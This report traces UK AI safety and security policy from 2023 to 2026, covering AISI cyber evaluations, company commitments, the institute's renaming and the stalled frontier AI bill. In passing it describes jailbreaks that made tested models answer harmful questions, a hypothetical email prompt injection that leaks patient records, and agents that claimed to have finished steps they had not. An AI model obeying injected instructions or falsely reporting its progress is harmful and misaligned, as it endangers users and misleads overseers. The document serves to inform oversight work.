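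The cyber test consisted of 105 capture-the-flag challenges. Eighty-three came from a public competition for high-school students, 12 came from one for university students, and experts wrote the other 10 privately. Each model had three attempts at each challenge.

The best models solved more than half of the school-level challenges. At university level they sometimes worked out how a program functioned, but made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography was the hardest for them. Their scores on the private challenges were similar to those on the public ones, which suggested they had not simply memorised published solutions.

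Two models completed 20 to 40 per cent of the agent tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and a third model completed less than 10 per cent. None completed any of the longer tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. The models often made good plans but did not test their work properly or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing steps that they had not finished.

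UK AISI acknowledged that the challenges in its cyber test were designed to teach students, so they might not measure the skills that mattered most in real attacks. It also said that its work provided no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

The most worrying result came from fairly basic jailbreaks that AISI wrote itself and tried on four of the models. When it asked each harmful question five times, every model complied at least once with almost every question, so the models' refusals gave little protection against a determined user. In May 2024 the public was relying more on the models' lack of skill, which was unlikely to last. AISI reported that by May 2026 two models had completed one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

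### The dispute over access

All five models in the May results were already on the market. At Bletchley Park, leading companies had also agreed to testing before release, when they would still have time to fix a serious problem.

In April 2024 Politico reported that AI companies were mostly not letting AISI test their models before release. According to its unnamed sources, OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI early access to their upcoming models. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without letting AISI test them first. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing.

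The companies did not reject testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that it was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice, and that the company was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not go through a separate process in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Google DeepMind said that AISI had access to some of its most capable models.

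Clegg's objection had some merit. A company that gave every interested government several weeks with each new model would release them much later, and the UK was a fairly small market. But the companies had accepted the principle at Bletchley Park only six months earlier, and the UK institute was one of very few bodies in the world able to do the work.

AISI gave a more positive account a few weeks later. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), it said it had tested one unnamed frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. This is consistent with Politico's report, because testing one model in six months was a start but far short of routine testing.

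AISI's access improved during the rest of the year. Anthropic gave it the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June, and by October AISI had run several tests of unreleased models. Outsiders still could not judge how thorough the tests were. In a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, one critic questioned the depth of AISI's access to that model and noted that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. Such filters matter in a cyber test because a model that refuses to attempt an attack will score low however skilled it is.

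Companies were gradually keeping their promises, but each could choose its own pace. Ministers had said in February that they might legislate if they lost confidence in voluntary measures, but they never said how many missed tests would lead them to do so.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies joined later, according to the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

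Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. If the company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

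This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. A company that kept its word would have a rule much like a capability trigger, requiring it to add safeguards or stop if a model could do a certain thing. METR, the research group that had tested early models for their ability to copy themselves, later checked the companies' policies for capability thresholds, measures against model theft, protections against misuse and conditions for halting a release (METR, 2025).

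But the companies set their own thresholds. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, each company's framework would set out the risks it considered intolerable. Companies would take advice from trusted bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate" (the US government for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta).

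The cyber thresholds of the leading companies differed a good deal by the end of 2024:

- OpenAI had adopted its framework in December 2023, before Seoul. It would not release a model that it still rated "high" for cybersecurity after adding safeguards. One way for a model to reach that rating was to find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended targets without human help.
- Google DeepMind had published its framework a few days before the summit. One of its warning levels was the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. Another was the ability to help an amateur carry out a severe attack, such as one that disrupted critical infrastructure.
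- Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024 and listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without setting a formal threshold for them.

Each company wrote its own thresholds, so a model that could break into poorly protected businesses by itself might reach a warning level at one company and not at another. Parliament had not voted on any of these thresholds, and no UK minister had the power to change them. Each company also judged whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and could later rewrite that threshold.

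At the end of the summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds later, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks". The UK government announced the agreement in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The announcement's main example was help with building biological and chemical weapons, and its headline points did not mention hacking.

Several supporters quoted in the UK government's press release thought laws should follow. Yoshua Bengio said the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said it would help lay the foundation for regulation in individual countries. The companies could at least test the idea before legislators made it a legal duty.

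### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested two models before their release and named them in the published results. The models were Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. OpenAI had trained o1 to spend longer reasoning before it answered.

The two institutes ran separate cyber tests. AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 32 of them private, and rated their difficulty from 0 to 6. Level 0 required no cyber security skills, level 1 required the skills of a technical person with little or no knowledge of the field, such as a software engineer, and level 6 required those of a well-resourced state. Most of the challenges were at levels 1 and 2. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. Both institutes gave the models ten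 attempts at each challenge.

| Model tested | AISI: non-expert tasks | AISI: apprentice tasks | US AISI: Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% (best other model: 82%) | 36% (29%) | 32.5% (35%) |
| o1 | 79% (90%) | 36% (46%) | 45% (35%) |

The models could clearly do more than school competitions required, but they were still weak by professional standards. Claude failed all eight tasks that required at least apprentice-level skill in planning and carrying out an attack. On Cybench, where the hardest challenge had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours, neither model solved any challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

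Human help was not always enough for the model to succeed. In one task, Claude had to get an administrator's login details from a website. AISI gave it the right strategy and part of the code, but it still failed to write a working attack. In another task, it consistently found two of three flaws but could not exploit the third, which involved cryptography.

The o1 model solved every Cybench challenge that any of the other models had solved and three more, all of them in cryptography. In their joint report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also mentioned earlier tests of a preview version, which could warn users when a technique might set off a victim's security alerts and advise them on how to avoid this.

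Many of the differences between models were too small to mean much. AISI's Claude test included only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so Claude's lead over its predecessor, 36 per cent to 29 per cent, came from solving one more task. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the spread of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For Claude's 36 per cent, that works out at about 13 percentage points either way.

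The upgraded Claude's score on apprentice tasks also changed, from 36 per cent in the first report to 46 per cent in the second, where it served as a comparison for o1. The institutes had tested a pre-release version for the first report, and AISI counted 13 apprentice tasks instead of 14 in the second, so the higher score may not reflect a real gain in skill. If a law had set a trigger at 40 per cent, Claude would have been below it in November and above it in December. The technical report was also inconsistent about o1's score, giving it as 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the results. NIST used the lower number.

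Most of the known problems would have made the models look less capable than they were. The institutes had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. AISI tried only one agent design, and Claude's results improved when staff fixed faults in the testing software. The early version of o1 had trouble using its tools, and AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of the model's abilities. The tests did not cover social engineering, although the NCSC had said in January that AI would help attackers most there. They also included no tasks at the level of a state's hackers.

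For these reasons, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or suitable for release. They shared their initial findings with the developers before the models came out. The Claude report became public four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and a summary of the o1 results became public 13 days after OpenAI's release. The companies decided whether to release their models. OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk "low" under its own framework and put the model on sale.

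## The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute, February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its initials and stayed inside DSIT. Earlier that week the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park.

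### What Kyle announced

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a government press release issued the same day, said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

AISI would set up a criminal misuse team to study such crimes with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the NCSC and the wider national security community.

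Officials also said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counted as discrimination.

Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, though he cited no evidence of public opinion.

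The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explained that safety is about preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. Cyberattacks fit easily under security. Losing control of an advanced AI system fits less well, because it needs no attacker, but Kyle kept it in AISI's remit. He told the Munich audience that losing control would be catastrophic and that AISI's researchers wanted to understand how it might happen.

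### How much of the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". That was true for cyberattacks, which AISI had made one of its two priorities in misuse research by February 2024, alongside chemical and biological weapons.

He was wrong about bias. In its November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government had promised to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the complete loss of human control. DSIT had planned to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and had said that both safety and security were in scope.

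AISI had also done some of this work. In an experiment it described in February 2024, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model to suggest a career for each. The model recommended that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent, but only 13 per cent of the time when they were less affluent. In the second case it usually suggested becoming a historian. AISI said then that it would build on this research.

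Bias was never at the centre of UK AISI's testing. Its first technical blog post, in May 2024, reported tests covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The clearest evidence of its focus after the renaming is *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, which listed six areas of risk.

| Subject | Plans in 2023 and early 2024 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
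| Cyberattacks | A priority | Separate risk area |
| Chemical and biological risks | A priority | Separate risk area, "dual-use science" |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included under "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation of people | Included | Separate risk area, "human influence" |
| Other effects on society | Included | Separate risk area, "societal resilience" |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | Separate risk area with its own team |
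| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not among the risk areas |

AISI described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. It planned to study subjects such as how far people rely on AI, how AI might affect the labour market, and the risks of building AI into critical infrastructure. These subjects have little to do with hostile states or criminals, so AISI's work still went beyond security in the usual sense.

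AISI also kept funding work on control. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was supporting the Alignment Project, a group of funders distributing up to £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. The Challenge Fund that AISI launched in March 2025 was smaller, at £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems.

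The institute was already growing before Kyle renamed it. In February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and it later passed 100. AISI's *About* gave its funding as £66 million a year while it was still part of DSIT. This is hard to compare with the £100 million that Sunak's government gave its predecessor, which was not an annual budget. The institute's link with the intelligence agencies became more visible under its interim director, Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ.

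### Changes in the cyber and crime research

By May 2025 AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests. It also used "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and AI worked with a model to find the limit of its abilities and how little human help it needed to finish a task. This made up for the fact that automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker might get out of the same model.

AISI planned to fix another weakness in its early research. Before the Bletchley summit, it had worked with the security company Trail of Bits to judge whether models helped novices carry out attacks. Experts compared the models' performance with their own, but nobody tested novices working without a model. In the new agenda, AISI proposed to give some unskilled people an AI model and others only the internet, and to compare their results on cyber tasks. It also planned to build cyber ranges and to study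 how developers might give defenders more access to powerful models than attackers get.

The criminal misuse team was slower to start. In July 2025, five months after the announcement, AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* still included an advert for someone to lead the team. The team planned to map how criminals might use AI, to test models and to look for ways to prevent misuse. It had also begun to search anonymised records of AI use for attempts at crime.

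One of AISI's early tests measured how readily models helped with crime. AISI worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help, including one on how to embezzle money from a company without the auditors noticing. It reworded and repeated the requests to make a large set, put them to several models, and had another AI model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the test used only text and single questions, and measured only whether a model complied. A substantial answer might still be wrong, or no better than what a criminal could find online.

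AISI also kept publishing, although Kyle had said in Munich that the government could not discuss its test results publicly and would share them with allies. In 2026, AISI was still publishing findings on named models, including an evaluation of the cyber skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as research on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

### No new powers

The new name gave the institute no legal powers. Kyle mentioned none in the speech, the written statement or the letter, and the government's promise to put AISI on a statutory footing was separate. He told the conference that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

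He did instruct AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI can test open models without permission because anyone can download them. Developers could still choose whether to give it access to closed models before release.

Kyle had evidence that could have supported a stronger policy. He said every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that the capabilities most relevant to national security were almost certain to keep improving. He concluded that the government needed to understand the risks better so that it could work with companies to reduce them.

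MPs and peers soon asked whether the institute would get regulatory powers. In March 2025 Clark was asked about giving it oversight of frontier models, with safety testing and enforcement. She replied that the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems, was refining its proposals and would hold a consultation. The answer had changed by October, when Lloyd was asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. She described its research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, but did not repeat the promise of legislation.

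### Objections to the new name

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected most strongly to the loss of the work on bias. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, accepted that any government must deal with threats to national security, as Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. But he said the government had promised to tackle a wider range of harms through AISI, and it was unclear whether there was still a plan for them. He also thought the narrower focus did not match what the public wanted, whereas Kyle told Onwurah the opposite. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that neglecting bias could turn people against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK.

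Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded work on reducing bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. Neither was an obvious replacement for a government team with early access to the most advanced models. When Narayan answered a question about bias in November 2025, he referred to the challenge in the past tense and pointed mainly to existing equality and data protection law.

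Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained instead that AISI had already been too narrow and that the government was "doubling down" (*UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*). She wanted an institute that would help organisations put AI to good use.

AI Now, an American research group, was more worried about AISI's new partners in defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), argued that frontier models have security flaws of their own and that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating these risks, but feared that superficial tests would make the models look ready for military use when they were not. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

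Onwurah had some reason for concern. The press release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A different unit handled that agreement, and the announcement did not link it to AISI's tests. But the government was now seeking business partnerships with companies whose models it also tested, and it depended on those companies for access to the models. Kyle's letter to Onwurah did not address this problem.

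Other critics thought the government was following Washington. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) connected the new name with the refusal to sign in Paris and the priorities of the Trump administration, which dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025. The timing makes this a plausible explanation for the name, but it explains much less about the research on cyberattacks, which began under Sunak and Biden. British ministers also kept talking about safety. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the government had formed the AI Security Institute because safety in AI was very important.

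### The code of practice for securing AI systems

On 31 January 2025, two weeks before the Munich speech, the government published DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It mainly covers attacks on AI systems rather than attacks made with AI.

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that reads incoming email. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions to forward patients' records, and the assistant does so. This attack on an AI system is called indirect prompt injection, and the code is meant to help prevent it. Now suppose the attacker instead asks a chatbot to find a flaw in the hospital's booking software and uses the flaw to get in. Here the AI is the attacker's tool, so making the chatbot harder to hack would not have helped the hospital, which may not use any AI itself.

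The code has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. They apply mainly to developers, the organisations that operate AI systems, and those that control the data. For example, developers should record where public training data came from, in case someone has tampered with it. They should also limit how fast outsiders can query a model, give AI systems only the permissions they need, have a plan for incidents and test security before release.

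The code is voluntary, so the word "shall" in many of its provisions marks what a company must do to follow the code and does not create a legal duty, as it normally would in a statute. DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) explains that DSIT and the NCSC intended the text to become the basis of a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. A customer could then write a contract that requires a supplier to meet that standard, but the government created no penalty for ignoring the code.

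The two problems partly overlap. A thief who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards and use it for hacking, so the code's advice to protect confidential models could prevent some attacks on other people. An attacker who takes over an AI agent may also be able to reach every system the agent can use. But a developer could guard its model perfectly and still sell it to customers who use it to break into computers. The code does not set a level of hacking ability at which a developer should withhold a model.

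### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

On 7 May 2025 the NCSC updated its January 2024 forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It was now mainly concerned about software flaws, and it was more specific about who would suffer.

Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten that time further. The agency thought this was highly likely to increase the threat to critical national infrastructure, especially to poorly protected systems that control physical equipment.

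AI would help defenders too, but the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" (at most 5 per cent on its yardstick) that all of them would have access to it by 2027. It judged that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with the threat and a large number that did not. If defences did not improve quickly enough, it saw a realistic possibility (40 to 50 per cent) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

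The NCSC expected only the most capable states to benefit fully from AI in the near term, because they had the money, expertise and training data. It thought most other attackers would adapt commercial or open-source models. It still expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools to beginners, and thought they were highly likely to concentrate on getting round the safeguards on existing models, which is one reason a company's safeguards also matter to people who never use its products.

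The NCSC also warned that developers rushing to release a leading model might put speed ahead of security and leave their systems open to attack. The code of practice addressed that risk, but only for companies that chose to follow it.

The NCSC judged it "unlikely", a chance of 25 to 35 per cent, that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. It expected that skilled people would still have to take part, though they would automate more of the steps. Officials had used the same word in Annex B in 2023 about fully automated hacking by 2025, so the stated likelihood was unchanged but the date was two years later. The NCSC's forecast was also narrower, since it covered only advanced attacks. A model that could take over a badly defended network by itself would not prove the forecast wrong, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

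## The promised frontier AI bill, July 2024 to December 2026

In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Conservatives had only set out conditions under which they might legislate. Labour won a large majority and could have passed its law without other parties' support, but it had not published a draft by 6 December 2026.

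### From the manifesto to the first delay

Shortly before the election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged whoever won to prepare for legislation. Its chair, Greg Clark, told the next government it "should stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported. The committee was also worried about reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release.

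On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that his new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. This was weaker than the manifesto because it committed the government only to seek legislation, which could take years. Ministers also published a list of about 40 bills for the session, which included the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but no AI bill.

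According to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025), Labour originally planned to introduce a short, narrowly drafted bill on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, within months of taking office. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn AISI into a public body at arm's length from ministers. Labour sources later said they had hoped to have the bill ready by Christmas.

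Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. The Guardian reported that ministers then chose to wait and align with his administration, because they feared that regulation might make the UK less attractive to AI companies. Feryal Clark explained the delay to Parliament by saying that the government was still refining its proposals.

Both explanations could be true, but the reported one, that the British government was waiting to align with Washington, had a weakness. Trump had just revoked Biden's order on AI, which left nothing in Washington to align with.

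### The wider bill and the missing consultation

In June 2025 Kyle planned instead to introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next parliamentary session. This postponed legislation by at least a year, since The Guardian's sources thought the next King's Speech might not take place until May 2026.

AI companies train their models on text, images and music, much of it under copyright. The government was already in a dispute with the House of Lords over a separate data bill and its own plan to let companies use such material unless the owner opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush had joined a campaign against the plan. A government source told the newspaper that the AI bill could be the "vehicle to find a solution on copyright", and that work on it would begin in earnest once the data bill passed.

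Combining testing with copyright was a poor way to get a testing law quickly. At Bletchley Park, the leading companies had already accepted the principle of government testing, but copyright set them against musicians, authors and newspapers. Ministers made a fairly limited safety measure wait for a much harder argument to end. A year later, peers were still complaining that the government had not even made AI companies identify the programs that collect material from websites.

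The promised consultation did not appear either. In July 2025 Clark cited the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in support of leaving most AI systems to existing regulators. By October ministers had stopped promising a law on the most powerful models.

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. It announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses try out new products in "sandboxes", supervised trials in which regulators relax some rules. Sandboxes may help companies that want to sell AI products, but they don't require developers to have their models tested for hacking skills.

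### The reasons ministers gave in 2026

Peers asked for an explanation in a debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked why his own government had dropped an important policy for a weaker one. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the dropped policy "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, also Labour, asked when the consultation would begin and whether ministers would consider regulating AI at the point of development.

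Baroness Lloyd, the minister, gave no date for a consultation in her speech. She said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that the government believed most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. In January the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed her on why the policy had changed, she replied that regulators understood their own sectors and that laws such as the Online Safety Act already covered some uses of AI.

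AI was already a general-purpose technology in July 2024, so that argument did not explain the change. It also fits cyberattacks badly. A medical regulator can check an AI tool that reads X-rays, because a hospital buys it and uses it openly. A criminal who uses a model to break into the same hospital does not work in any regulated sector, and the police can act only if they find him. The company that built the model may be the only one able to reduce that risk before the attack.

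In the same week as the debate, Trump issued an executive order for federal agencies to review powerful new models before release. Baroness Alexander told the Lords that the order compelled companies to submit their models, but Lord Taylor of Warwick, an independent peer, treated the scheme as voluntary and asked for a compulsory British version. Whether or not the scheme was compulsory, the British government, which had reportedly waited for Washington, now had an American policy to compare with its own.

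### The bill under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, talked about the dangers of advanced AI much more than his predecessor but did not revive the bill.

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support a ban, proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for new legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee objected that AI developers could pass legal liability on to the organisations that used their systems, even though the developers were often better able to prevent harm. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the right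 to a remedy, so a law based on its report might not have covered hacking.

Burnham preferred to work with other governments first. He told the United Nations that the UK could act as an "honest broker" and help draw up one set of global principles for frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* noted that Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far domestic rules should go and which risks they should cover.

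On 30 November the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree common principles first. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offered ways to add requirements but did not fully address the wider problems of AI. The government had no timetable for a separate bill.

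Burnham hoped that the G20 group of large economies would agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. He accepted that governments might need to start introducing safeguards sooner. But if a British bill had to wait for the compact, it would probably not become law before 2028, four years after the manifesto.

The prime minister's principles for the compact included rapid reporting of incidents and independent checks on how developers managed risk. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), he suggested that independent experts might even work inside the companies' laboratories. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that he was "offering" AISI's expertise to help companies with independent evaluation, which they could still decline.

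On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, comparing this with safety assessments in aviation and medicine. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law requiring pre-release testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his view that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone.

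### What the bill would have required

The only detailed public account of Labour's first bill comes from the press. The Guardian reported that the bill would have required companies to hand over their models to AISI for testing. Tech Monitor described the same duty but relied on The Guardian, so its article is not independent confirmation. In November 2024, Kyle said he would make the testing agreements binding, which is consistent with both reports.

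None of these accounts mentions a threshold for hacking skill. The Guardian said the bill was meant to address concerns that AI could become advanced enough to threaten humanity. It is also unclear how the bill would have defined the models it covered, how long before release a company would have had to submit a model, or what the penalty for refusing would have been.

A duty to be tested also differs from a capability trigger because it imposes no consequences based on the result. A company would have met the reported duty by submitting its model, whatever AISI found.

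The duty would still have been worth having, because developers could no longer have refused testing or handed over their models too late for the results to matter. AISI would also have gathered the evidence Parliament would need to write a sensible trigger later. If ministers had also given legal force to the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, some cyber thresholds might have entered the law, but the companies would have written those thresholds themselves.

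Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a much broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in November 2023. It was a private member's bill, meaning it came from an individual member of Parliament rather than the government. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. Such bills rarely become law without government support, and this one did not become law.

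His bill would have set up an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Any business that developed, deployed or used AI would have had to appoint an officer responsible for it and let the auditors examine its systems. Companies that trained AI would also have had to keep records of the third-party data and intellectual property they used.

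These duties would have applied to a recruitment company that used software to reject job applicants. Lord Holmes mentioned this kind of harm first when he argued for a law in the June 2026 debate. The duties would have been less useful against a model with dangerous hacking skills. An auditor might have noticed the danger, but the bill set no limit on a model's hacking ability.

In 2026, Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, proposed a third bill to put AISI on a statutory footing. It did not come up in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority, so Parliament did not consider it.

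| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Main requirement | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's first bill, as reported | Developers of large language models | Hand over models to AISI for testing | None reported |
| Lord Holmes's bill | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Appoint an AI officer and allow audits | None |
| Lord Tarassenko's bill | AISI | Test advanced AI and advise government and Parliament as an independent body | None described |

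### The case for binding duties

Supporters' main argument for a law is that voluntary access can end suddenly. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained its access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

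This episode is weaker evidence for a law than its supporters might like. The companies were waiting because the US government had asked them to, not because they had tired of British testers. A British statute could have let the UK fine them or keep the untested models off the British market, but it could not have changed what Washington wanted, and a company caught between the two governments would probably have obeyed the American one. A law would do more against a company that decided for itself that testing was a nuisance.

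The lack of any power to stop a release is a better argument. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos model to the general public because of the model's hacking abilities. Lord Watson told the Lords that a company more interested in profit might have decided otherwise, and that the country could not rely on private companies to do the right thing. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, thought the case showed that regulation was unnecessary. He argued that Anthropic had a commercial incentive to take safety seriously, since it had submitted the model to AISI. But one company's responsible decision is weak evidence of what its competitors would do.

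The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee backed legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November. They wrote that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI and identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt deployment. They also warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. They wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

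Public opinion also appears to favour regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a nationally representative survey of more than 3,500 UK residents in March 2025. In it, 88 per cent thought the government should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. More than 75 per cent wanted the government or regulators, not private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

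In June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones quoted further findings from the Ada Lovelace Institute that 89 per cent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 48 per cent rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries.

Very large majorities support regulation when a question mentions only danger, but support falls to 48 per cent when a question mentions competition with other countries. Some of the other 52 per cent may have been undecided rather than in favour of lighter rules. None of these figures measures support for a law on hacking ability, or how people would feel if such a law delayed the models they use at work. They do make it hard for ministers to claim that voters are the obstacle to regulation.

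### The case against them

Ministers' most forceful objection in late 2026 was that Britain depends on models made by others. It has no developer of its own to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic or the leading Chinese companies. Reynolds said that a British law could achieve only a limited amount because development was concentrated in the United States and China. He also thought that a law intended to slow development might leave Britain without the technology it needed to protect itself.

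Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave the example of a flaw that someone using OpenAI's tools had found in October in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. If British defenders get such tools later than everyone else, they will also repair their software later. Smith was objecting to the AI clause the government had just added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the argument applies to any duty on foreign developers.

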